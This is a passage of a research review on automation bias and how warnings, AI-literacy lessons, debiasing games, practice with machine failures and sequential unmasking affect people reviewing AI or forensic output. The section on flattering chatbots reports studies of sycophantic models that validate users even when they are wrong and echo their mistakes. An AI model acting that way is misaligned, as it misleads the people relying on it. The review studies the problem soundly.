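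The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new people and added a group that worked without AI. This time, warned participants made errors on 32% of the images where the AI was wrong and unwarned participants on 35%, but the difference was not significant. People without AI made errors on 4% of the same images.

The published error rates can be turned into an average number of mistakes per person on the 60 images:

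| Experiment and group | Errors on the 10 images where the AI was wrong | Errors on the other 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1: "80% correct" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 1: no information | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 2: general warning | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 2: no warning | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 3: general warning | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 3: no warning | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 3: warning, but no AI | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

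Each image had only two possible answers, so an error on one of the other 50 images meant rejecting a right recommendation. Warned participants did this slightly more often, but the increase was much smaller than the number of wrong recommendations they caught in the first two experiments. The warning seems to have helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones, rather than just making them readier to reject everything. This makes sense for this task, because a suspicious participant could find the answer by looking at the cells.

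In the third experiment, people with AI made about twice as many errors as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning. The AI did help with one kind of image, the mirror image of the kind it got wrong. People without AI made errors on those images 13% of the time. Overall, though, the AI's mistakes caused more errors than its help prevented.

It is unclear why the same warning worked in the second experiment but not in the third. The task and the source of participants were the same, and the main changes were the extra group and some messages explaining whether the AI was on or off. The difference in results could be due to chance. When the two results are averaged, with more weight on the more precise one, the warning reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16). A general warning probably helps on this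 task, but by less than the second experiment suggests.

After Vicente and Matute switched the AI off, warned participants made its characteristic mistake 15% of the time and unwarned participants 24%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers still take their results as evidence that the warning kept people from learning the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group made the mistake significantly more often than people who had never used the AI, who made it 6% of the time. But showing an effect of the warning requires a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

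### Lessons about how chatbots work

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high school seniors either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and students who read it rejected more of the correct advice.

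This resembles the earlier hypothetical example of a warned reviewer, except that the students didn't catch more errors. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them find the wrong answers. Students can check a recommendation by solving the puzzle themselves. If they can't solve it, they have only a general level of trust to go on, and a text about language models changes that level for right and wrong answers alike.

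Peters and Scharlau got a similar result. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research center where they work, describes two experiments in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse as the task went on. Urging participants to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it. Participants still had to judge which pieces of advice were wrong.

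The best result for teaching comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 students aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, students learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They also worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it, judge the response and revise the prompt if necessary.

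Two days later, all the students worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, but nobody told the students this. For each problem, students used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged the chatbot's answer, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and then wrote an answer in their own words.

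Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group, but the two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good enough. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the control group.

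These results are encouraging, and the increase in follow-up questions is large. The workshop students became more suspicious, but they also knew what to do when an answer looked inadequate. Students in the control group scored about four points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt than on problems where they kept it, while workshop students had no such drop.

The design leaves some doubt about how much of this the workshop caused. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker students were more likely to be absent, the workshop group would look better than it should. The workshop group was also not significantly better than the others at telling good prompts from incomplete ones (average $d'$ of 0.53 versus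 0.28). Because the workshop combined explanation with practice, the results don't show whether the explanation alone would have helped.

Other tests of AI education measure outcomes less closely related to reviewing AI output. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults to a control group or to an animation or set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. They mainly measured whether people intended to ask ChatGPT about lower-risk or higher-risk situations. Influencing those intentions is a sensible aim for public education, but a hospital reviewer usually cannot choose whether the AI produces an answer and has to find out whether that answer is wrong.

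### Physicians with 20 hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied people who had more expertise and had taken a much longer course. Their randomized trial included 44 physicians in Pakistan and ran from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

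The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT along with their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

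Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The second group received wrong advice on only half the cases, so if their scores on the other half were unaffected, the errors lowered their scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

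The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice even after a fairly substantial course. It cannot show that the course did nothing, because it had no comparison group of untrained physicians. The course could have prevented almost half of the harm, if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, or none of it, if they would have lost 14.

The 14-point difference is also harder to interpret because no group worked without AI. The comparison group got good advice on the same cases, so a physician who recognized and ignored a wrong recommendation could still score lower than a colleague whose recommendation pointed to the right diagnosis. Some of the difference probably reflects the benefit of good advice rather than harm from wrong advice.

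Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also objected that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A misleading note from a colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. To show that the physicians were deferring to a machine, the researchers would have needed to give other physicians the same errors under a human name. Goulas and colleagues made this comparison with teachers and found that the AI label made only a small difference.

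The objection is a good reason not to call the whole effect automation bias, but a different cause would not make the patient any safer. The objection matters more for what a course should teach. If physicians are misled mainly because a plausible wrong diagnosis is hard to ignore, lessons about the weaknesses of language models will address only a small part of the problem. Physicians would need to get better at testing a suggested diagnosis against the evidence, whatever its source.

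### Warnings about flattering chatbots

Some warnings concern sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner throughout the conversation. The second group's banner stated that the chatbot was AI, not human. The third group's warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and the fourth group's added a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being to that warning.

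The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made participants trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably change how strongly they believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a warning can change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence on them, and might give a false sense of protection. They cite a similar finding about overconfidence in political discussions.

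The difference between the labels' effects on opinion and on influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and lowered participants' belief that they were in the right by a similar amount, 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. Before the study, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the confidence intervals for belief in being right extended past that, to 0.19 and 0.20 for the two stronger labels. The results rule out a large effect on influence, but the labels may have had a small, useful one that even this large study could not confirm.

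Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons the labels might have failed. The labels did not change how understood and validated people felt during the conversation, and flattery may work through those feelings rather than through a considered opinion of the chatbot. People may also accept that others are open to flattery while doubting that they are themselves, much as forensic examiners do with bias. Or a label may make people wrongly believe they understand the system, which could make them more willing to rely on it.

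These results apply only partly to reviewers, because asking for advice differs from reviewing. The participants were discussing their own behavior and had a personal stake in hearing they were right. They had no record to check the chatbot's opinion against, and the researchers could not score their final views as correct or incorrect. Someone checking an AI's reading of a scan has the scan and usually has no personal stake in the answer. A warning can prompt that person to look at the scan again, while someone asking about a quarrel has little new to look at. Review becomes more like asking for advice when reviewers can chat with the system. For example, a caseworker who writes that a risk score seems too high may get an agreeable reply and treat it as a second opinion.

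Advice from a flattering model can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a measurably sycophantic language model improved people's accuracy on average on questions with an objective answer and made them more confident. Making the model more sycophantic reduced how much it brought people's choices closer together. A warning that led people to ignore such a model altogether could make them less accurate overall.

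A course on sycophancy can also try to change what the AI produces. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, gave 60 people with little experience of chatbots survival problems that involved ranking items by importance. Participants made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it. When a participant's first ranking included more items that experts had left out, the AI's advice tended to include more of them too. The more of a participant's mistakes the AI repeated, the worse the participant's final ranking was.

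Everyone then watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. The control group also watched a second video with general tips on writing prompts. The other group learned to look out for the AI agreeing with them, to leave personal assumptions out of their prompts, and to ask for criticism and evidence. Afterwards, the AI was much less likely to put the items this group had misplaced in exactly the same wrong positions. But it repeated their mistakes about as often overall, and their final rankings were no more accurate than the control group's.

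Both groups had seen the warning, so the trial compares two kinds of instruction rather than awareness with no awareness. Neither group's accuracy improved significantly from before the videos to after them, but this is the only evidence about the warning, and it is weak with so few people. The reduction in copying is also uncertain. The specially trained group had started out higher on a related measure, how closely the AI's order of the mistaken items followed the participant's, so some of its later fall may have been a return to normal.

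### Learning about one's own stereotypes before hiring

Reviewers may also need to guard against biases that they share with the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five job candidates to interview. Two well-qualified candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four had résumés of similar quality, while the fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers made up the AI's recommendations, some of which favored one race.

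Participants chose White and other candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations were even-handed. When the AI was strongly biased, they chose the group it favored up to about 90% of the time. For high-status jobs, the estimated probability of choosing mostly White candidates was 49% without AI, 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended no White candidates.

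Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures when different categories share a key, here racial groups and high or low status. Employers sometimes use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes by 13%, and suggest it could make people more resistant to biased AI.

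The statistical support for this is weak. Task order had a significantly different effect for high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the follow-up comparisons between particular groups was significant. The 13% figure comes from a trend in those comparisons.

The result also may not show resistance to AI, because the analysis averaged over all the recommendations, including trials with no AI. The test may have made people favor unstereotypical candidates whatever the AI recommended. They would then reject more recommendations from an AI that favored White candidates for high-status jobs, but accept more from an AI with the opposite bias. Such a change in preference is useful only if the AI favors stereotypical candidates. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices, so there is little reason to think they were correcting a bias they had discovered in themselves.

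Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. Their choices hardly changed when a strongly biased AI followed familiar stereotypes, but moved by 49% on average when an equally biased AI went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resisted the first kind of bias because it was more obvious. This is plausible, but participants rated the recommendations after making their choices, so some may have called them unimportant because they remembered disagreeing with them.

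### Why warnings help in some tasks and not others

Whether reviewers can see the error seems to matter most. Awareness had the best results in the tissue task, where the evidence that the AI was wrong was on the screen, and in the French classroom, where students could compare a prompt with the problem on paper and notice what was missing. A student stuck on a math puzzle had nothing comparable to look at. In the hiring study, the candidates were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong. The bias was visible only in the pattern across many choices, and each participant saw just three sets of recommendations.

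However, warned reviewers can accept wrong output even when they are able to spot the error. In the third tissue experiment, warned participants still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations, although people without AI almost never made those mistakes. Vicente and Matute point out that people may follow advice even on easy tasks to avoid conflict, or to avoid being blamed for an error they made by contradicting the AI. A warning that AI can be wrong does not address this fear of blame.

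A task's difficulty is hard to separate from the visibility of its errors, because errors are usually easier to see in easier tasks, but difficulty probably matters in its own right too. Checking the color of some cells takes a few seconds, so a slightly more suspicious person can do it every time, but checking a diagnosis may mean repeating most of the work that the AI was supposed to save. The positive results are therefore less useful than they first appear, because organizations often want help with the cases that people find slow or difficult. They also use AI on easy tasks, to get through more cases or to spare tired staff, and a warning might be worth having there.

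The evidence that specific warnings work better than general ones is poor. In the tissue task, telling people that 20% of recommendations were wrong reduced acceptance of wrong output by 16 points. The general warning reduced it by 12 points in one experiment and 3 in the next. These results come from different groups of people and are too imprecise to rank the two messages. The sycophancy labels had no reliable effect on users' judgments of their own behavior, even though they described exactly how the chatbot might mislead users.

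Reviewers lack specific information about which outputs to check and how to check them. None of the tissue warnings mentioned that the AI failed on one particular mix of colors, a detail that would have pointed participants straight to the errors. The French workshop came closer by teaching students to compare an answer with the goal of the task and to ask again if it fell short. If a hospital had tested a system well enough, it could tell its radiologists, for instance, that the system tends to miss small fractures near the wrist.

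These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in many ways at once, including participants' age and expertise, the length of the teaching and the share of output that was wrong. A direct test would give the same warning to people doing easy and hard versions of one task. It would also need to include an AI that is usually right, because warnings can make people trust a sound AI too little. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read a warning about bias trusted a model less even though it was fair.

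## Which kinds of training change judgment, and do the effects last?

Most of the warnings and courses described so far gave people information and left them to apply it. The French workshop also had students practice on real chatbot answers. In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff listed four ways a trainer can address a bias: warn people that it exists, teach them which way it pushes their judgments, give them feedback on their own judgments, and coach them through extended practice. A one-line warning does only the first. The best evidence that training works comes from programs that include feedback and practice.

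Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) argue in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that training is useful outside the laboratory only if its effects last and carry over to new contexts. Both conditions matter for reviewers, who may encounter a convincing wrong output months after a course, in a kind of case the course didn't cover.

### Games that show players their own bias

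In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared a video with a computer game. In their first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh completed a laboratory session in which they were randomly assigned to watch the video for 30 minutes or play the game for about an hour. Both taught them about confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character when circumstances explain it better.

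The video defined each bias, showed acted examples and suggested ways to avoid it. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbor and made decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each of three levels, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their decisions had been. They then worked through practice problems and got immediate feedback on their answers.

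Participants took tests of bias before the training, right after it and eight weeks later. The second experiment used a similar plan with 238 people, a new video and game, and a final test after 12 weeks. It covered anchoring and two other biases: assuming that other people think as we do, and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. The table shows how far bias fell, in standard deviations.

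| Bias | Game, right after | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, right after | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All three biases, first experiment | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| All three biases, second experiment | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

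These are large effects for an hour's training, and much of the improvement was still there two or three months later, though the game's effect on confirmation bias fell by about half within eight weeks. The video worked as well as the game for anchoring, so people can sometimes learn to resist a bias without personal feedback.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether participants could recognize the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, the video raised scores from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the game raised them only from 36 to 59. Yet the people who played the game showed less bias afterward than those who watched the video. Naming a bias and avoiding it therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and practice helps more with avoiding it. The game also took twice as long as the video, which could account for some of its advantage. But extra time on the same material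 should also have improved people's knowledge, and the game improved it less than the video did.

The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Morewedge and colleagues rotated three versions of each test, which stops people from reusing remembered answers but not from getting used to the type of question. About a fifth of the participants in each experiment skipped the final test. Several of the researchers had helped make the games, although independent analysts checked the data and confirmed the results.

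Some evidence suggests that players learned more than how to answer the practice questions. The first game taught three kinds of confirmation bias problem, and the tests included three more. Players improved on both sets, and eight weeks later they did about equally well on each. But the tests followed lessons about bias, so players had good reason to watch for it, whereas reviewers need to watch for it when nobody has mentioned bias for weeks.

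### A hidden test of transfer

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested the first game under those harder conditions. The researchers offered it to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, as training in managerial decisions, and almost all of them volunteered. The students also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, where a different member of staff gave them the case and nobody connected it with the game. Some students happened to play before the case and others had signed up for a later session, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

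In the case, the head of a motor racing team has to decide whether to enter a race or withdraw at considerable cost. The story and the potential winnings favor racing. One graph shows no clear pattern in the temperatures at which the team's engines have failed. A second graph shows the temperatures at races where no engine failed. Comparing the two graphs shows that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The case is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

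Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes this as a 29% reduction, but the two percentages give 19%, which is the figure in the abstract on the journal's page. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 25. The training seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar problem, but most trained students still made the wrong decision.

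Students chose their own sessions, so the groups may have differed from the start. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game may have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found that the difference in decisions remained after they adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also remained among students who played within a few days before or after the case. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been better.

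It is less certain how long the benefit lasted. Among students who had played the game up to 11 days before the case, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played at least 43 days before. Sellier and colleagues point out that this difference is not significant, but the gap between the 63% and the untrained students' 72% could easily be chance too. Much of the effect may have faded within days. Of the 50 students who had played in the three days before the case, 48% chose to race, which implies that about 63% of everyone who had played earlier did. That pattern could also be chance, but the evidence for an effect is clearly better in the first few days than after six weeks.

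It is also unclear whether the training made students better at telling when to race and when to withdraw, or only made them more cautious. The right answer was to withdraw, so a student who had simply become more cautious would also have done better. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that adjusting for confidence did not remove the effect. This does not rule out greater caution, because people can be confident and cautious at once. A second case in which the evidence favored racing would have been a better test.

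The students' written reasons do not settle this either. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but they did not give significantly more arguments against it. They also did not use temperature more, although it should have determined their decision. Some students may have written their reasons to fit a decision they had already made.

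PsyPost's article on the study, *Rewiring decision making*, notes that the result comes from a single field experiment and that researchers still have to explain why the game's effects transferred better than those of earlier training.

### Training that changes attitudes more than behavior

Training against social bias has a less encouraging record outside the laboratory. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) describes a field experiment by Chang and colleagues at a large professional services firm. Employees watched an hour-long video about gender bias, bias in general or an unrelated topic. Both bias videos taught strategies for controlling bias. Employees who saw them expressed more support for women and stronger intentions to back inclusion initiatives. But when they later had the chance to mentor new colleagues or nominate someone for recognition,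 they did no more for women than the other employees.

CREST's *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement*, a synthesis of 38 studies from workplaces, courts, healthcare and education, similarly reports that anti-bias training may make people more aware of bias but does not consistently lead to fairer decisions.

These results apply only indirectly to AI review. Mentoring a colleague takes time and goodwill, and nobody can mark the choice to do it as correct or incorrect. Reviewers who learn about automation bias usually already want to catch errors. Still, the training at the firm would have looked successful on a questionnaire, so an organization that evaluates its reviewer training by asking people what they learned or intend to do could easily be misled.

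### Meeting a machine's failures during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested a kind of training closer to AI review. In the experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which showed its information for ten seconds. They had all learned to find and manage faults themselves in an earlier four-hour session.

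Everyone was then warned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They practiced with the aid on ten faults. The aid caught all ten for half the students. The other students got no alarm for two of the faults, and after each practice period the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults.

During the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had met failures during practice. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the two groups missed it at similar rates, 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned from a single failure during the test what the second had learned during practice.

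For the last fault, the aid sounded the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the groups barely differed. Students who had experienced missed alarms in practice looked at the instruments more often when everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students.

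Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the opposite pattern. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during practice later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. However, they were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing.

In both experiments, students learned which part of the aid was unreliable without coming to distrust all of it. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because people need to tell a system's reliable functions from its unreliable ones to trust it to the right degree. But it also means that practice with one type of failure gives little protection against another. If a hospital's AI both flags suspicious scans and suggests diagnoses, radiologists there would need to practice on scans that the AI failed to flag and on scans that it flagged but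 misdiagnosed.

### Why a failure may teach more than a warning

One likely reason is that practicing with an aid that makes no mistakes weakens an earlier warning about its failures. The students who had only heard about failures then watched the aid handle all ten faults in practice and nine more in the test, so they had seen it succeed 19 times before it failed. Many organizations introduce AI in the same way, by warning that it can make mistakes and then giving a demonstration in which everything works.

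People who see the aid fail also learn what to look for. The warning "the aid can fail" might mean a false alarm, a missing alarm or a wrong diagnosis, and each requires a different check. A student who has seen oxygen run low without an alarm knows to look at the oxygen gauge even when no alarm sounds.

Feedback may also help people accept that the warning applies to them. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, quote Mowen and Gaeth's argument that decision makers may not see their own fallibility until they are "personally confronted with it." The forensic examiners who thought bias affected only their colleagues had mostly never been confronted in this way, because they rarely found out when they were wrong.

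Wilson and Brekke argued that people cannot properly correct a bias without knowing its size. Someone who learns that they accepted six of ten planted errors has at least a rough idea of how large their bias is. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews evidence that fits this explanation. Practice with feedback reduced discrimination in favor of attractive people, while financial incentives had no effect. Wanting to be fair was apparently not enough if people could not tell how much looks were influencing them.

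The spacecraft experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right, and it had only about a dozen students in each group. The test came in the same session as the training, so the experiment did not measure whether the effect lasts. Bahner and colleagues did not report whether the more watchful students raised more false alarms or neglected their other tasks.

About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it, so more checking would not have prevented every error. These students may have misunderstood the readings, discounted them or barely taken them in. Training for reviewers would therefore need to include practice in interpreting evidence as well as reminders to look at it.

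*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on people who work with automated systems, however, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or in novices, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. But training that doesn't prevent bias may still reduce it. The students who experienced missed alarms still overlooked some faults, though far fewer than the others at first. Simple practice usually means using a machine that works, which encourages people to stop checking.

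### A lesson about a single bias

Teaching people about a bias can help even without much practice. Siebert and Siebert studied belief perseverance, in which people hold on to an opinion after learning that the information behind it was false. Their 251 participants read misinformation and then a retraction. The researchers then tried three remedies: explaining belief perseverance (awareness training), asking people to think of reasons why an alternative claim might be true (counter-explanation), and arguing directly against the misinformation (counter-speech).

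Siebert and Siebert compared participants' opinions after each remedy with their opinions before reading the misinformation. Awareness training and counter-explanation both had medium effects, while counter-speech had a very large one. Awareness training also took them less time and effort than counter-explanation.

The training had an unusual advantage because it came after the retraction. Participants already knew which information was false and only had to stop relying on it, whereas a reviewer usually has to find the error first. The closest equivalent in AI review would be a doctor who still leans towards an AI's diagnosis after learning that it analyzed the wrong patient's scan. A short reminder about belief perseverance might well help that doctor, but it would be less useful to one who didn't know anything was wrong.

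Counter-speech, which argues against the claim itself, worked better than awareness training about the bias. But someone has to know that a claim is false before they can argue against it, and in AI review it is the reviewer who has to find that out.

### Knowledge of bias and knowledge of the system

The evidence suggests that knowing a particular system's weaknesses, such as a tendency to miss small fractures near the wrist, prevents more errors than knowing that people accept machine output too readily. This advantage appears to depend on reviewers having practiced using what they know about the system.

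The spacecraft experiment supports this most directly. Every student had received the general warning, and the difference came from experiencing a specific failure, which helped only with failures of that type. Siebert and Siebert describe a misinformation experiment by Tully, Vraga and Bode that also fits. It compared two kinds of message on Twitter. One reminded readers that their own views influence which news they choose and how they interpret it. The other gave tips for recognizing fake news, and only the tips made misinformation seem less credible.

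Practice can improve judgment on one kind of task without improving it on others, as weather forecasters show. Morewedge and colleagues note that forecasters' estimates of the chance of rain are well calibrated, but that they are overconfident on general knowledge questions. Axt and To attribute the forecasters' skill partly to constant, unambiguous feedback, since they soon find out whether it rained. Reviewers of AI output rarely get such clear feedback unless someone arranges it.

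General principles are still useful. Axt and To describe a study of logical reasoning in which people improved only when they both learned abstract rules and practiced on examples. The business students also had no practice with racing engines, so what they carried over from the game must have been fairly general. Knowledge of bias may be most valuable for errors that nobody has found yet, because a list of known failures cannot include them. It may also persuade reviewers that they need practice.

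This is partly an inference, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of knowledge among people reviewing AI output. A direct test would give some reviewers a lesson on automation bias, others practice on the system's known errors, and others both, with an untrained group for comparison. Researchers would then test everyone on familiar errors, unfamiliar errors and correct output, immediately and again some months later.

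Training on real errors also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to find the errors first, and a system update may remove some and introduce others. Reviewers trained on the old errors might then confidently check the wrong things, so a hospital would have to repeat its tests and training whenever the system changed substantially.

The error rate in the practice set also matters. Trainers will want to include plenty of errors, because reviewers would learn slowly from a set in which nearly everything was right. But reviewers may adjust their threshold to the error rate they see in training. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier has a $d'$ of 1.64 and checks an AI that is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. With the best threshold for that error rate, the reviewer makes about 14 errors per hundred cases. If half the practice cases are wrong, the best threshold for the practice set is $c = 0$. A reviewer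 who keeps that threshold at work will accept about 4 wrong outputs and reject about 16 or 17 right ones per hundred cases. That makes nearly 21 errors, compared with 20 if nobody reviewed the output. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling reviewers the system's real error rate and ending the course with a set of cases that matches it.

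## What is sequential unmasking, and how well has it been tested?

Unlike training, which tries to change how people deal with information that could mislead them, sequential unmasking changes when they see it. Examiners first record what the crime-scene evidence shows before looking at reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile, or at other facts about the case. Forensic scientists proposed this for DNA in 2008 and later extended it to other kinds of evidence. The reasoning behind it is strong, but there is very little direct evidence that it makes examiners' conclusions more accurate.

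### The 2008 proposal for DNA

The procedure comes from *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), a letter to a forensic journal about DNA samples that are hard to interpret. A sample may be damaged, contain very little DNA or mix DNA from several people. Analysts examine places in the DNA where people carry different variants, called alleles, and identify each allele by a number. Each person inherits one allele from each parent at each place, and the two can be the same.

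Suppose a swab from the victim of a sexual assault clearly shows alleles 11, 13 and 16 at one place in the DNA, plus a faint trace of 18 that may only be noise. The victim has 11 and 13. If the attacker shares neither allele with her, he has either two copies of 16 or a 16 and an 18. An analyst who knows that the suspect has 16 and 18 may count the faint trace as real. If the suspect had two copies of 16, the same analyst might dismiss the trace as noise, so the swab could be read as matching either man.

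This would also make the match look stronger than it is. If 10% of the alleles in the population are 16 and 5% are 18, about 1% of people have two copies of 16 (0.1 × 0.1) and another 1% have a 16 and an 18 (2 × 0.1 × 0.05). The analyst would report that one person in a hundred matches the sample, but would have accepted two in a hundred as a match. Laboratories multiply the figures from many places in the DNA, so the same ambiguity at five places would make the evidence look 32 times as strong as it is.

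Under the procedure Krane and colleagues proposed, the analyst starts with the results from the swab alone. They record which alleles are present, how many people contributed DNA and how likely it is that the test missed some alleles, and list the alleles that would include or exclude someone as a contributor. In the example, the analyst has to decide at this stage what to do about the 18. The analyst then sees the victim's profile, works out what remains for the other contributor and updates the list. Next, the laboratory calculates how common matching people are in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording that figure.

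A case manager, who knows the whole case, decides what to test and how, and keeps irrelevant facts from the analyst. Krane and colleagues pointed out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect when they search a DNA database, so the procedure is feasible.

### Limits on changing the first reading

The 2008 procedure let examiners change their first reading after seeing the reference material, as long as they documented the change. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) considered this too permissive, because documenting a change does not show whether bias caused it. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), restricts changes but still allows some, because a clear reference print can alert an examiner to a real mistake.

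They suggested several possible restrictions. A laboratory could cap the number of changes at some proportion of the original analysis, or let examiners add to it but not delete anything. But the second rule would not have stopped the FBI examiner in the Mayfield case from adding five points that did not exist on the true finger. A third option is to make the restriction depend on the examiner's initial confidence.

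In a hypothetical burglary, police find a blurred fingerprint on a window frame and arrest a man, who confesses. Under this third option, the case manager withholds the confession and gives the examiner only the print from the window. The examiner marks twelve points where a ridge ends or splits, and colors each one green for certain, yellow for less certain or red for questionable. After the examiner saves this record, the case manager releases the suspect's print.

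The examiner had used yellow to mark a ridge ending on the window print, but the suspect's print has a split there. The examiner looks at the window print again, decides that the ridge does split, and records both readings and the reason for the change. The examiner also wants to delete a green point that has no counterpart in the suspect's print. This is more worrying, because the examiner was sure of that point until it counted against a match. Dror and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could ask another examiner to review such a change blind, or prohibit it.

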